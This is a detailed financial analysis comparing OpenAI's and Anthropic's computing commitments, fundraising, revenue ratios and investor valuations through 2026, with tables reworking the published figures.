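OpenAI went looking for new suppliers because it was short of chips. In February 2025 it had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 because it had "run out of GPUs", its chief executive, Sam Altman, said. Several months later, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*, OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft, which left it free to buy cloud capacity from anyone. By the end of 2025 it had announced the following large deals.

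| Supplier | Value | Length | Firmness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $350bn (estimate) | From late 2026 | Plan for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, no published price |
| Oracle | $300bn | Five years from 2027 | Signed contract, exit terms unpublished |
| Microsoft | $250bn | Unpublished | Signed contract, exit terms unpublished |
| Nvidia | $100bn | From late 2026 | Letter of intent |
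| AMD | about $90bn (estimate) | From late 2026 | Agreement for 6 gigawatts of chips, in stages |
| Amazon | $38bn | Seven years | Signed contract, exit terms unpublished |
| CoreWeave | $22bn | To 2029 | Signed contracts, partly cancellable |
| **Total** | **$1,150bn** | | |

That leaves about $250 billion of the $1.4 trillion unexplained. Altman based that total on computing capacity, not on a sum of contracts. In October 2025 he said it was the cost over time of about 30 gigawatts, and in November he said it covered eight years. A gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor. OpenAI's executives put the cost of each gigawatt at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*, and 30 gigawatts at slightly less than that comes to $1.4 trillion.

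The firmest part of the headline total is the $610 billion (44%) that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave for cloud computing. From 2027 the Oracle contract alone would cost about $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Outsiders could not tell how easily OpenAI could cancel even these contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a count of signed compute contracts, found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts as late as November 2026. It warns that the lack of published terms doesn't mean OpenAI can cancel them.

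The chip deals were much less firm. In the Nvidia deal, Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Listing that sum as a commitment by OpenAI is therefore odd, although buying that many chips would have cost OpenAI or its suppliers well over $100 billion. AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, in return for large chip purchases. Broadcom and OpenAI published no price for their deal. The $350 billion figure comes from multiplying 10 gigawatts by an industry rule of thumb of $35 billion per gigawatt for chips.

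Adding the chip deals to the cloud contracts may also count some hardware twice, since the chips in Oracle's and Microsoft's data centers could come from those same deals.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told the Financial Times that "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments". Dario Amodei called such announcements "kind of frothy" in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). Both had a point, but their criticism also weakens the comparison that made Anthropic look thrifty. If OpenAI was never going to spend much of the $1.4 trillion, the total is poor evidence of how wasteful it was.

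### What OpenAI has since done with the total

In February 2026 OpenAI began telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, confirmed the figure with a person familiar with the matter. It looked like a cut of more than half, but the two figures cover different periods. If OpenAI had spread $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, five years of it would come to

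$1.4 trillion × 5/8 = $875 billion

OpenAI's actual spending schedule started slowly, because the Oracle contract begins in 2027 and the first chips under the big chip deals were not due until late 2026. OpenAI would therefore have spent less than $875 billion by 2030 even if it had met every commitment. The February figure probably reflected a cut in planned spending, though a smaller one than the headlines implied.

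A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That is 43% more than February's figure and close to the even share of the original total. Stan cautions that part of the increase may be a change of definition, because February's figure covered "compute" and July's covered "computing power and infrastructure".

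In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) mentioned disputed reports that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled. Nvidia ended up buying a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). By November 2026, AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts, up from about $610 billion at the start of the year, mainly because OpenAI had promised Amazon another $100 billion. That total covers only contracts with cloud companies and the chipmaker Cerebras, and includes nothing for Broadcom, Nvidia or AMD. The part of the $1.4 trillion that was firm in January remained so, but most of the rest had still not turned into contracts that outsiders could count.

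### Anthropic's $100 billion

Three deals from late 2025 total $101 billion and are probably the source of the $100 billion figure, although the match could be a coincidence.

Anthropic's largest spending commitment was a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs them. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025 and said the sites would start opening in 2026. That month it also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In December the chipmaker Broadcom disclosed $21 billion of orders from Anthropic for racks of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps to design and supply.

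Anthropic also had a deal with Google itself, announced in October 2025, for up to a million TPUs. The companies said only that it was worth tens of billions of dollars, and it probably overlapped with the Broadcom orders. No one had published a figure for Anthropic's future payments to Amazon, whose chips made up about half of Anthropic's fleet. The $100 billion figure was therefore more likely too low than too high.

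The three deals were not equally binding. The $50 billion was an announced building plan, not a contract to pay that amount. Broadcom's orders were firmer because a chipmaker has to reserve factory capacity for them. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports from the draft prospectus that Anthropic must pay $31.4 billion under the Microsoft contract between November 2026 and May 2033, and can leave only if Microsoft seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach. AIStockWire adds a smaller exception for some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The contract averages about $4.8 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's entire revenue in 2025.

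Nobody outside the companies could see those terms in January 2026, so investors could not have known that at least this contract limited Anthropic's options, despite its talk of caution. Dollar for dollar, Anthropic's commitments may have been harder to escape than OpenAI's, which a comparison of totals doesn't show. Anthropic's advantage in size was also brief, because contracts it signed later in the year brought its total to $671.5 billion by November, by AIStockWire's count.

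### The other figures in circulation

January articles comparing the two companies also used figures for money raised, revenue, future cash needs and the date of the first profit. Several of these figures were less comparable than they looked.

By the usual press counts, OpenAI had raised over $60 billion from investors and Anthropic at least $40 billion. Anthropic's figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. For example, when Anthropic signed the Microsoft contract, Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to a combined $15 billion in it. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts Anthropic's total at about $125 billion after two rounds in 2026 totaling $95 billion, which implies that it had raised only about $30 billion by the end of 2025.

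The comparisons set OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion against Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $8 billion to $10 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said its own run rate had topped $20 billion in 2025.

OpenAI also expected to burn $115 billion in cash from 2025 to 2029. Some accounts described this as planned spending, which made it hard to reconcile with the $1.4 trillion. Because the forecast was for cash burn, OpenAI could spend $500 billion over the five years and stay within it if customers paid $385 billion. The forecast therefore depended on an enormous rise in revenue. By May 2026 OpenAI had raised its forecast to about $305 billion for 2026 to 2030, and by July it had lowered that to $278 billion. Moving the period by one year accounts for only part of the increase from $115 billion.

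The bank HSBC had come closer in November 2025, when it estimated that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI, according to projections given to investors that Kahn cites. Kahn also reports that Anthropic was on course to burn $2.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's forecast implied an average burn of $23 billion a year, though OpenAI expected to burn the most in later years.

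The two forecasts of a first profit deserve little weight on their own, because both came from presentations to investors who were deciding whether to put in more money, and both assumed extraordinary growth. Anthropic told investors that its revenue could reach as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. Its revenue passed the 2026 figure within nine months, so that forecast was too cautious, but an outsider could not have known this from the January figures.

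### Working the ratios

OpenAI's $1.4 trillion was about 108 times its $13 billion of revenue, while Anthropic's $100 billion was 10 to 12.5 times its run rate of $8 billion to $10 billion. Relative to revenue, OpenAI had bet roughly ten times as much on its own growth.

The January figures showed almost no difference, however, between the companies in revenue per dollar raised, the measure closest to the usual meaning of capital efficiency. OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue on $60 billion raised from investors, or 22 cents per dollar. Anthropic had $8 billion to $10 billion on $40 billion, or 20 to 25 cents.

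However, both comparisons use OpenAI's full-year revenue but Anthropic's run rate, which makes Anthropic look better. Anthropic later reported its actual 2025 revenue, $4.585 billion, in its prospectus. The table repeats the calculations using the same kind of figure for both companies, with run rates of $20 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic.

| Revenue figure used | Commitments ÷ revenue, OpenAI | Commitments ÷ revenue, Anthropic | Revenue per dollar raised, OpenAI | Revenue per dollar raised, Anthropic |
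|---|---|---|---|---|
| January comparison (mixed) | 108 | 10 to 12.5 | $0.22 | $0.20 to $0.25 |
| Run rate for both | 70 | 11 | $0.33 | $0.23 |
| 2025 revenue for both | 108 | 22 | $0.22 | $0.11 |

Anthropic's actual revenue per dollar raised was about half of OpenAI's. The two companies appeared tied in January only because of the mismatch.

The press had a good estimate of Anthropic's annualized sales rate in December 2025, but compared it with OpenAI's actual revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Sacra's figures from the prospectus show revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves about $2.04 billion for the last three. Annualized, that is about $8.2 billion, which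 is within the range the press was using.

OpenAI's lead on revenue per dollar raised doesn't depend much on the uncertain fundraising totals. If Anthropic had raised only the $30 billion that Sacra's figures imply, it would have earned 15 cents per dollar in 2025, still well behind OpenAI. It would have matched OpenAI only if it had raised about $21 billion or less. The gap nearly closes when run rates are used instead of 2025 revenue, with Anthropic at 30 cents and OpenAI at 33.

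Dividing one year's revenue by all the money ever raised penalizes the faster-growing company, which in 2025 was Anthropic. Its revenue grew twelvefold that year, while OpenAI's run rate went from roughly $6 billion to just over $20 billion. Anthropic also raised $13 billion in September 2025, and that money had less than four months to produce any revenue before the year ended. An investor in January might reasonably have preferred Anthropic for its growth, but that growth does not show that Anthropic already got more revenue than OpenAI from each dollar raised.

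Anthropic's advantage on commitments is more robust. It shrinks from about ten times to about five when both ratios use 2025 revenue, and to about six when both use run rates. A stricter count includes only OpenAI's cloud contracts, which total $610 billion, or 47 times its revenue, and excludes the Fluidstack plan from Anthropic's total, which leaves $51 billion, or 11 times its revenue. OpenAI's ratio is still about four times as high on that count.

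Based on 2025 spending rather than future commitments, Anthropic took in less revenue per dollar of compute than OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, cites the draft prospectus for Anthropic's spending of $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure that year, which works out to 63 cents of revenue per dollar spent. OpenAI, with $13 billion of revenue and about $16.3 billion of cloud spending, took in about 80 cents. The two cost figures may not cover exactly the same things, but using the lower press estimate of $6.8 billion for Anthropic only raises its result to 67 cents.

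By January 2026, Anthropic had been more careful than OpenAI about committing to future spending, but it had not yet earned more than OpenAI from the money it had raised or spent.

### Who pays for the data centres

Revenue per dollar raised covers only money from the lab's own investors, but a data centre also needs money from the companies that build and equip it. Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that when Anthropic rents from a company such as Microsoft, the supplier pays for the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that is $40 billion of equipment. A lab that built a single gigawatt for itself would need almost as much as OpenAI had raised in its history, and more than Anthropic had raised.

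The suppliers often borrow the money. In November 2025 the Financial Times counted about $96 billion of debt tied to OpenAI's partners. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion of it, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the data centre builder Crusoe had taken loans of $28 billion. Adding all $96 billion to the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised would cut its revenue per dollar of capital from 22 cents to 8, but that is too harsh a measure because much of the debt was for sites that had not yet opened and so could not have earned anything. Even so, much of the capital behind OpenAI's growth never appeared in its fundraising total.

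Stan points out that partners finance much of the building, which is also how OpenAI could raise its spending plan between February and July 2026 while lowering its cash-burn forecast. Oracle was still raising money for the building work in the autumn. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports that Oracle said in November it had all the funding it needed for the contract.

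Anthropic, like OpenAI, rented most of its compute from suppliers. Its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about 3% of its revenue, but this did not make it unusually efficient compared with OpenAI. A comparison of either company with Google would be badly skewed, because Google builds its own data centres.

A lab that rents its machines still pays for them, but later. The rent has to cover the supplier's equipment, interest and profit, and the lab records it as an operating cost once the machines are running. A lab that rents therefore tends to look better on revenue per dollar raised, and worse on revenue per dollar of operating cost, than one that owns its machines. If the lab stops paying rent, the supplier still owes the debt on the equipment.

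Some suppliers were also investors, which makes the fundraising totals even harder to interpret. When OpenAI signed its Amazon contract, Fortune (2025) reported investors' concern that several of its deals were "circular" and that OpenAI could not afford what it had promised to buy. Anthropic's arrangement with Microsoft and Nvidia was similar. If a supplier invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends that $5 billion on the supplier's chips, the lab's fundraising total rises by $5 billion although no outside money has arrived. This resembles a discount that the lab pays for in shares. It makes the lab's revenue per dollar raised look lower, and the supplier's sales look higher, than if the supplier had charged less.

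### Free users and unspent money

OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the end of 2025, and most of them paid nothing. Its $13 billion of annual revenue came to about $16 per user. Anthropic had tens of millions of individual users, according to press reports that Kahn cites, and most of its revenue came from businesses. Every question from a free user costs OpenAI money without adding revenue, so a large free audience lowers its revenue per user and per dollar spent.

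Part of the cost of OpenAI's free service, however, was the cost of building an audience for advertising. Axios described mass adoption through free access and advertising as OpenAI's strategy, and by February 2026 the company was testing advertisements on some users. Earning $10 a year in this way from each of its 800 million users would bring in $8 billion, equal to more than 60% of its 2025 revenue. January's figures were not enough to tell whether this strategy would succeed. Anthropic had chosen customers who pay sooner, which made its spending on compute easier to justify at the time but gave it far fewer people to sell to later.

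The table also counts money that Anthropic had raised but not yet spent. The company ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it had raised $40 billion, about half was unspent, and its 2025 revenue came to 23 cents for each of those dollars it had spent, about twice the 11 cents in the table.

OpenAI had unspent money too. It has not published audited accounts that would allow the same calculation, but SoftBank paid it about $22 billion, the last part of a $40 billion investment, in the final days of December 2025, and OpenAI almost certainly did not spend that before the year ended. Excluding that payment alone raises OpenAI's revenue from 22 cents per dollar to about 34 cents per remaining dollar, so OpenAI is still ahead of Anthropic on this version of the measure.

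## How the contrast was expected to affect investors

CNBC reasoned in January that OpenAI's approach would remain the industry standard if markets kept paying for scale, and that Anthropic would gain if investors came to want efficiency. It did not predict which company investors would prefer.

### From lower spending to a higher share price

A shareholder owns a claim on future profits, so lower spending matters only if it makes that claim worth more. It can do so by bringing profits forward. Anthropic expected to break even two years before OpenAI, and Edwards reports that Deutsche Bank also thought Anthropic had the easier path to profit. An investor who requires a return of 15% a year values a dollar of profit at about 76 cents if it arrives two years late (1 ÷ 1.15²).

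A company that burns less cash also has to sell fewer new shares, and each sale shrinks the part that existing holders own:

part of the company sold = money raised ÷ valuation after the round

A company worth $100 billion that raises $25 billion gives new investors a fifth of its equity (25 ÷ 125). If it raises only $5 billion, it gives them less than 5%.

The last benefit is a smaller loss if growth is slower than expected. Suppose two labs each expect $50 billion of revenue, and one has contracted for $45 billion of compute and the other for $30 billion. If each earns only $25 billion, the first loses $20 billion and the second $5 billion, before other costs. But if demand reaches $80 billion, the second lab may not have enough compute to meet it.

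An investor who believes the steepest growth forecasts should prefer the lab that has bought more compute. OpenAI made this case to its own investors in April 2026, telling them it had secured 8 gigawatts of capacity and claiming Anthropic would not reach that level until the end of 2027, according to *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (Financial Times, in The Irish Times, 2026). Anthropic was suffering outages at the time, and a person involved in OpenAI's infrastructure said that "even if our model is less good, we can just serve it".

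### The doubters

Paul Wick, who runs technology funds at Seligman Investments, criticized the AI companies as a group, saying they lose money and must keep raising more. On this view, Anthropic's thrift lets it last longer on the money it raises, but it still needs investors to provide more for as long as it loses money. If investors lost confidence in AI, they would probably lose it in both labs at once. Fund managers are likely buyers in an IPO and gain from a low price, but Wick was right that the companies were losing money.

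The Economist had explained in December why private money for the labs might run short. Private assets under management worldwide had stopped growing at just over $20 trillion, while the labs' funding rounds kept getting bigger and still relied on a small number of backers. Stock markets have far more money, but their investors are choosier. Alibaba had earned $4 billion in the year before its listing, but Uber listed at a loss in 2019. Uber's shares stayed above their IPO price only after four years, once it had positive cash flow, and even then an investor would have done better with an index fund.

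More recent listings were not encouraging either. In *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Stanford (2026) counts 17 private companies worth over $1 billion that went public in 2025, 14 of them at a lower valuation than before. Stanford also recalls that the office-rental company WeWork cancelled its IPO in 2019 after its prospectus exposed weak finances. Investors then began to put profitability first. A similar scare in 2026 might have made Anthropic's thrift more attractive relative to OpenAI's spending, while lowering the price of both companies.

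Others thought the entire market was overpriced. Michael Burry, the investor who bet correctly on the 2008 financial crisis, said in December that "this bubble looks an awful lot like the dotcom bubble". He wanted to bet against technology shares, so he had a stake in that view. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank with no known stake, warned more generally that risks build up when credit is plentiful and interest rates are falling. Angelo Bochanis of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, made a narrower point, telling the Associated Press that "a single earnings report could tank a stock" (O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*).

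Jeff Richards of Notable Capital, which had invested in Anthropic, wanted the companies' numbers made public. His request doesn't answer Wick, but publishing the numbers is a sensible way to settle the argument. Notable stood to gain from a listing, which would let it sell its shares. But a backer who expected weak accounts would have had little reason to ask for them, so the request is mild evidence of confidence. Jeremy Abelson of Irving Investors was also more favourable. His firm invests in technology companies around the time they list, so it does better when large companies go public.

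### What forecasters thought the companies were worth

In March Stanford tentatively estimated IPO valuations of $1.5 trillion for SpaceX, $1 trillion for OpenAI and $500 billion for Anthropic, with proceeds of $50 billion, $35 billion and $25 billion. In February the venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *SpaceX, OpenAI & Anthropic IPOs*, had estimated a similar combined valuation of $2.9 trillion. Tunguz calculated that if the three companies sold the usual portion of their shares, they would need to raise $432 billion to $576 billion, nearly as much as all US IPOs had raised in ten years. Stanford's estimated proceeds are much lower because it assumed the companies would sell less than 4% of their combined value.

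Stanford called OpenAI "capital inefficient" because OpenAI's 2025 revenue was small relative to the money it had raised, although Anthropic did worse on that measure. OpenAI's expected cash burn was a better reason for concern.

Coatue, an investment firm that co-led Anthropic's February funding round, had a much higher figure in mind. Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*, obtained slides that the firm had shown to prospective investors in January. Coatue was trying to raise money with them, so they were a sales pitch. They give profit as EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax and the wearing out of equipment. Coatue expected Anthropic to lose $14 billion on $18 billion of revenue in 2026, then to earn $48 billion on $200 billion in 2031, as Digital Today reports. The valuation comes from multiplying three numbers:

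$200 billion revenue × 24% margin × about 41.6 = $1,995 billion

Efficiency affects this calculation through the margin. If Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue instead of 24%, it would be worth half as much. But revenue also has to grow elevenfold in five years to reach $200 billion, and without that growth even an excellent margin would leave the valuation far below $2 trillion. Coatue was willing to invest even though it expected Anthropic to lose 78 cents per dollar of revenue that year, which suggests that it was not attracted by near-term thrift.

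By August, expectations had risen much further. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic's IPO valuation would be based on projected 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, roughly what Coatue had forecast for 2031. Gerut (2026) objected in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* that the company, which had barely turned a profit, would need profits like Amazon's to justify a $2 trillion valuation.

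### The private funding rounds of 2026

Private investors had to value both companies well before the public did. The table compares Anthropic's two rounds with OpenAI's. The valuations include the money raised in each round, and the run rates are the latest figures the companies or the press had reported when it closed.

| | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, May |
|---|---|---|---|
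| Money raised | $30bn | $122bn | $65bn |
| Valuation | $380bn | $852bn | $965bn |
| Part of the company sold | 8% | 14% | 7% |
| Run-rate revenue | $14bn | $25bn | $47bn |
| Valuation ÷ run rate | 27 | 34 | 21 |

GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the February round with Coatue. That round included part of the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised in November. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the May round, which included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. Anthropic announced the May round on the 28th, four days before it said it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. TechCrunch's *Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts* (2026) reports that several investors described the round as greatly oversubscribed.

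OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its round was oversubscribed too, but more of its money came with conditions. Ken Smythe, whose firm Next Round Capital arranges sales of private shares, told Bloomberg that Amazon was putting in only $15 billion of its $50 billion at first, and that the rest depended on OpenAI going public or developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human mind can.

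CNBC had set out two possibilities, but investors funded both companies. At least 95 investors held both by September, according to PitchBook data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said few large funds wanted to say they had missed both. Investors who bought shares in both to avoid the embarrassment of missing out were not expressing much of a view on efficiency.

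The rounds also contradict the idea that Anthropic would need to sell fewer shares. In under four months it raised $95 billion, more than twice what it had raised in its whole earlier history. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic before February owned about 0.86% after May, roughly the same dilution that OpenAI's shareholders experienced in March. The value of that stake still rose from $3.5 billion to $8.3 billion, because Anthropic's valuation increased. Daniela Amodei said in June that Anthropic was moving toward a listing mainly to raise capital, because training and running the models has "a really big upfront cost".

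The lead investors' stated reasons were mostly growth and the product. In the announcement of the February round (Anthropic, 2026), Philippe Laffont of Coatue praised the company's focus on coding and its "ability to rapidly scale its offerings", and Choo Yong Cheen of GIC called it the clear leader in AI for businesses. Chris Emanuel, also of GIC, cited the leadership and its technical depth in a separate statement (GIC, 2026). In the May announcement (Anthropic, 2026), Brad Gerstner of Altimeter cited large-scale adoption, and Marc Stad of Dragoneer cited "breathtaking" technical progress. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks mentioned culture and commercial momentum, and Alfred Lin of Sequoia said Claude was learning how businesses work.

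None of these investors mentioned low spending or an early profit. Quotations in a press release are advertising, and they may have studied the costs closely in private. But Anthropic's president had been promoting the company's efficiency on television only weeks before the first round, so the investors could easily have praised it.

### Demand for resold shares

Investors and employees can sometimes sell their shares in a private company to new buyers in what is called the secondary market. The company receives no money from these sales. It can usually block them, so many buyers instead buy a stake in a fund that holds the shares.

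By the spring of 2026 these buyers preferred Anthropic. Parmar (2026), in *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers*, reports that about six institutions had asked Smythe's firm to sell roughly $600 million of OpenAI shares. The firm could not find a buyer among hundreds of institutional investors, while its clients had $2 billion ready for Anthropic. Bids valued OpenAI at about $765 billion, 10% below its latest round, and Anthropic at about $600 billion, more than 50% above its own. Goldman Sachs was charging wealthy clients its usual cut of the profits on Anthropic shares, often 15% to 20%, but banks were offering OpenAI shares with no such fee.

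Other trading platforms recorded the same shift. Augment's *The Power 20's First Real Divergence* reports that OpenAI's share price fell 22% in the first quarter, while Anthropic's rose 59%. By late April, Anthropic was trading at a valuation of around $1 trillion on the platform Forge, ahead of OpenAI at $880 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026). Anthropic had turned down venture capital offers at valuations of $800 billion or more, according to Smalera.

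These prices are weak evidence of what a whole company is worth. They come from small trades, often by buyers who have no right to see the accounts, and the people quoting them tend to earn money when shares change hands. Scarcity also pushed Anthropic's price up. In April its staff could sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion, but many kept them, according to Augment, which was unsurprising since outside bids were much higher. By contrast, Smythe said OpenAI's fundraising had left investors holding so much stock that even large buyers could not absorb what was for sale. This is the only way in which raising less money seems to have helped Anthropic's price, though its growth was probably a bigger reason for the demand.

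Some buyers thought Anthropic was cheap. Adam Crawley, a co-founder of Augment, told Parmar that people were betting on its valuation catching up with OpenAI's. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI's March price made sense only if it could list at $1.2 trillion or more, which was hard to justify when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion. A low price could explain the demand for Anthropic in April, but not in September, when it was trading at about $1.4 trillion and the broker Christine Healey still estimated demand at three to five times supply, according to *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026). Clara Vydyanath of Underline Capital, however, told Garfinkle that Anthropic now felt overpriced and OpenAI underpriced.

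### Efficiency or growth

Smythe said investors were looking at OpenAI's losses and its spending on power and data centres, and considered Anthropic "more disciplined". Parmar also found investors wary of OpenAI's costs. Crawley said investors also favoured Anthropic because it was growing faster among business customers.

The May round is particularly hard to interpret because investors received both kinds of good news at once. Anthropic showed them a forecast of $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue, up from $4.8 billion in the first, and a first operating profit of $559 million, according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* reports that the company's compute costs had fallen to 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Four quarters of that profit would total $2.2 billion, and the $965 billion valuation was about 430 times that amount. The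 profit may have reassured investors that the business could work, but they were paying almost entirely for profits that Anthropic had yet to earn.

Growth also accounts for the entire rise in valuation between February and May. Anthropic's run rate rose 3.4 times and its valuation 2.5 times, so investors paid less per dollar of revenue in May, just as the company was becoming profitable. They had paid more per dollar for OpenAI in March than for Anthropic in either round. If efficiency had been the main attraction, they would more likely have paid more for Anthropic than for OpenAI, and more in May than in February. This is only suggestive, because such multiples usually fall as a company grows and the two companies count revenue differently. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in April that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was overstated by roughly $8 billion. Cutting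 Anthropic's other run rates by the same proportion raises its multiples to 37 in February, above OpenAI's 34, and 28 in May, still below it.

A better test would need news that should move the shares in opposite directions under the two explanations, such as a quarter in which Anthropic's sales beat expectations while its losses widened. A rise in the shares would mean buyers were paying for growth, and a fall would mean they cared more about costs. Comparing two labs that grew at the same pace on very different budgets would be just as useful, but no such pair existed in 2026.

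The closest thing to such a test came in the weeks before the May round, when Anthropic became much less frugal. It signed up for as much as five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom, and rented more chips from SpaceX. Investors who had bought shares because of the company's restraint had reason to worry, but the round was oversubscribed at two and a half times February's valuation. Anthropic advertised the new capacity in the announcement. More compute let it serve more customers, which investors seeking growth would have wanted.

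## Anthropic's computing commitments during 2026

Three months before the May round, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Dario Amodei that a company expecting AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years should want the biggest data centres it could get. Amodei replied that Anthropic was not buying even more compute because a lab has to reserve data centres a year or two before using them, and so signs the contracts before it knows how much revenue will be available to pay for them.

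### A forecast that is wrong by a year

In Amodei's round numbers, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. A lab that trusted the trend could order compute worth $1 trillion a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed five years of payments, so the lab would be committing to pay $5 trillion.

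| What happens | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Yearly compute bill | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, as forecast | $1,000bn | $1,000bn | None |
| Revenue a fifth below forecast | $800bn | $1,000bn | $200bn |
| Fivefold growth | $250bn | $1,000bn | $750bn |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $100bn | $1,000bn | $900bn |

Amodei gave the $800 billion figure himself and said that "no hedge on earth" could save the company in that case. The last two rows follow from his other examples. Before salaries and other costs, even the smallest miss leaves a gap of $200 billion a year, more than Anthropic had raised from investors in total by mid-2026.

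He had made a similar argument at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said Anthropic plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

This is a strong argument against buying $1 trillion of compute, but it doesn't settle how much a lab should buy. Amodei told Patel that by "responsible" he meant Anthropic had done the calculation, not that it was buying a small amount. He suspected that some rivals, which he accused of "YOLOing", had not done the calculation. He also said Anthropic was buying about as much as "the biggest players in the game". That may have been fair if he meant other AI labs, but it was not true of the big technology companies. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, notes that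 Amazon alone planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, about twice Anthropic's commitments for all future years combined.

### The cost of buying too little

Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of a lab's finances. The lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for inference and half for research and training. Each dollar of inference compute supports three dollars of revenue, so the lab takes in $150 billion and makes a profit of $50 billion. The table applies his model to other levels of demand, with the compute bill fixed at $100 billion.

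| Customer demand | Compute used for inference | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75bn | $25bn | $75bn | –$25bn |
| $150bn | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $240bn | $80bn | $20bn | $140bn |
| $400bn | $100bn | None | $200bn, with $100bn of demand unmet |

In this model, a lab makes its largest profits when it has bought too little compute. But if it uses its research machines to serve customers, it will probably have a worse AI model the following year, and customers it can't serve may go to a competitor and stay there. Patel asked whether forecasting a profit therefore meant that Anthropic was systematically underinvesting in compute. Amodei said no, and attributed profits and losses to how hard demand is to predict.

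The lab in the model's example breaks even at $100 billion of revenue, a third less than it expects, so it can buy enough compute for the likely level of demand and still survive a fairly large shortfall. Anthropic could plan for a bad year in the same way, without limiting its compute purchases to what a bad year would require. Amodei called Anthropic's margins a buffer for this reason.

Amodei was right that buying too much compute is a more serious mistake than buying too little, since a company can recover from lost sales but not from bankruptcy. The argument is weaker when competitors have bought more, because customers can switch to OpenAI if Anthropic is short of compute and OpenAI is not.

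### From $100 billion to $895.4 billion

Anthropic entered 2026 with $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The total of $104.8 billion is close to the $100 billion in January's press reports.

| Date | Purchases and leases |
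|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $104.8bn |
| 30 June 2026 | $587.0bn |
| Filing of 2 November 2026 | $895.4bn |
| Filing of 10 November 2026 | $900.9bn |

The first two rows are sums that may be slightly too high because some of the prospectus's measures overlap, according to Global Data Center Hub. The last two rows are Anthropic's own totals and include contracts it signed after the end of September.

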